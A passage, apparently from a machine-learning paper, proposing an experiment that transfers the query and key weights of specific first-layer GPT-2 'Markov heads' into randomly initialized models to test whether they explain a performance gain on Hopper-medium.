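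Markov heads could still add to this general benefit. Researchers could test this by transferring the heads without the rest of GPT-2. They would copy the query and key weights of L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 into a randomly initialized model of the same size, and those of three other first-layer heads into a second such model. The output-value weights would stay random in both, so any difference in score would come from where the heads attend. If the model with Markov heads scored near 78 on Hopper-medium and the other scored near 67, that would be good evidence that these heads explain the gain. Repeating the comparison with only one time step of context would show whether ignoring the past contributes to the gain.
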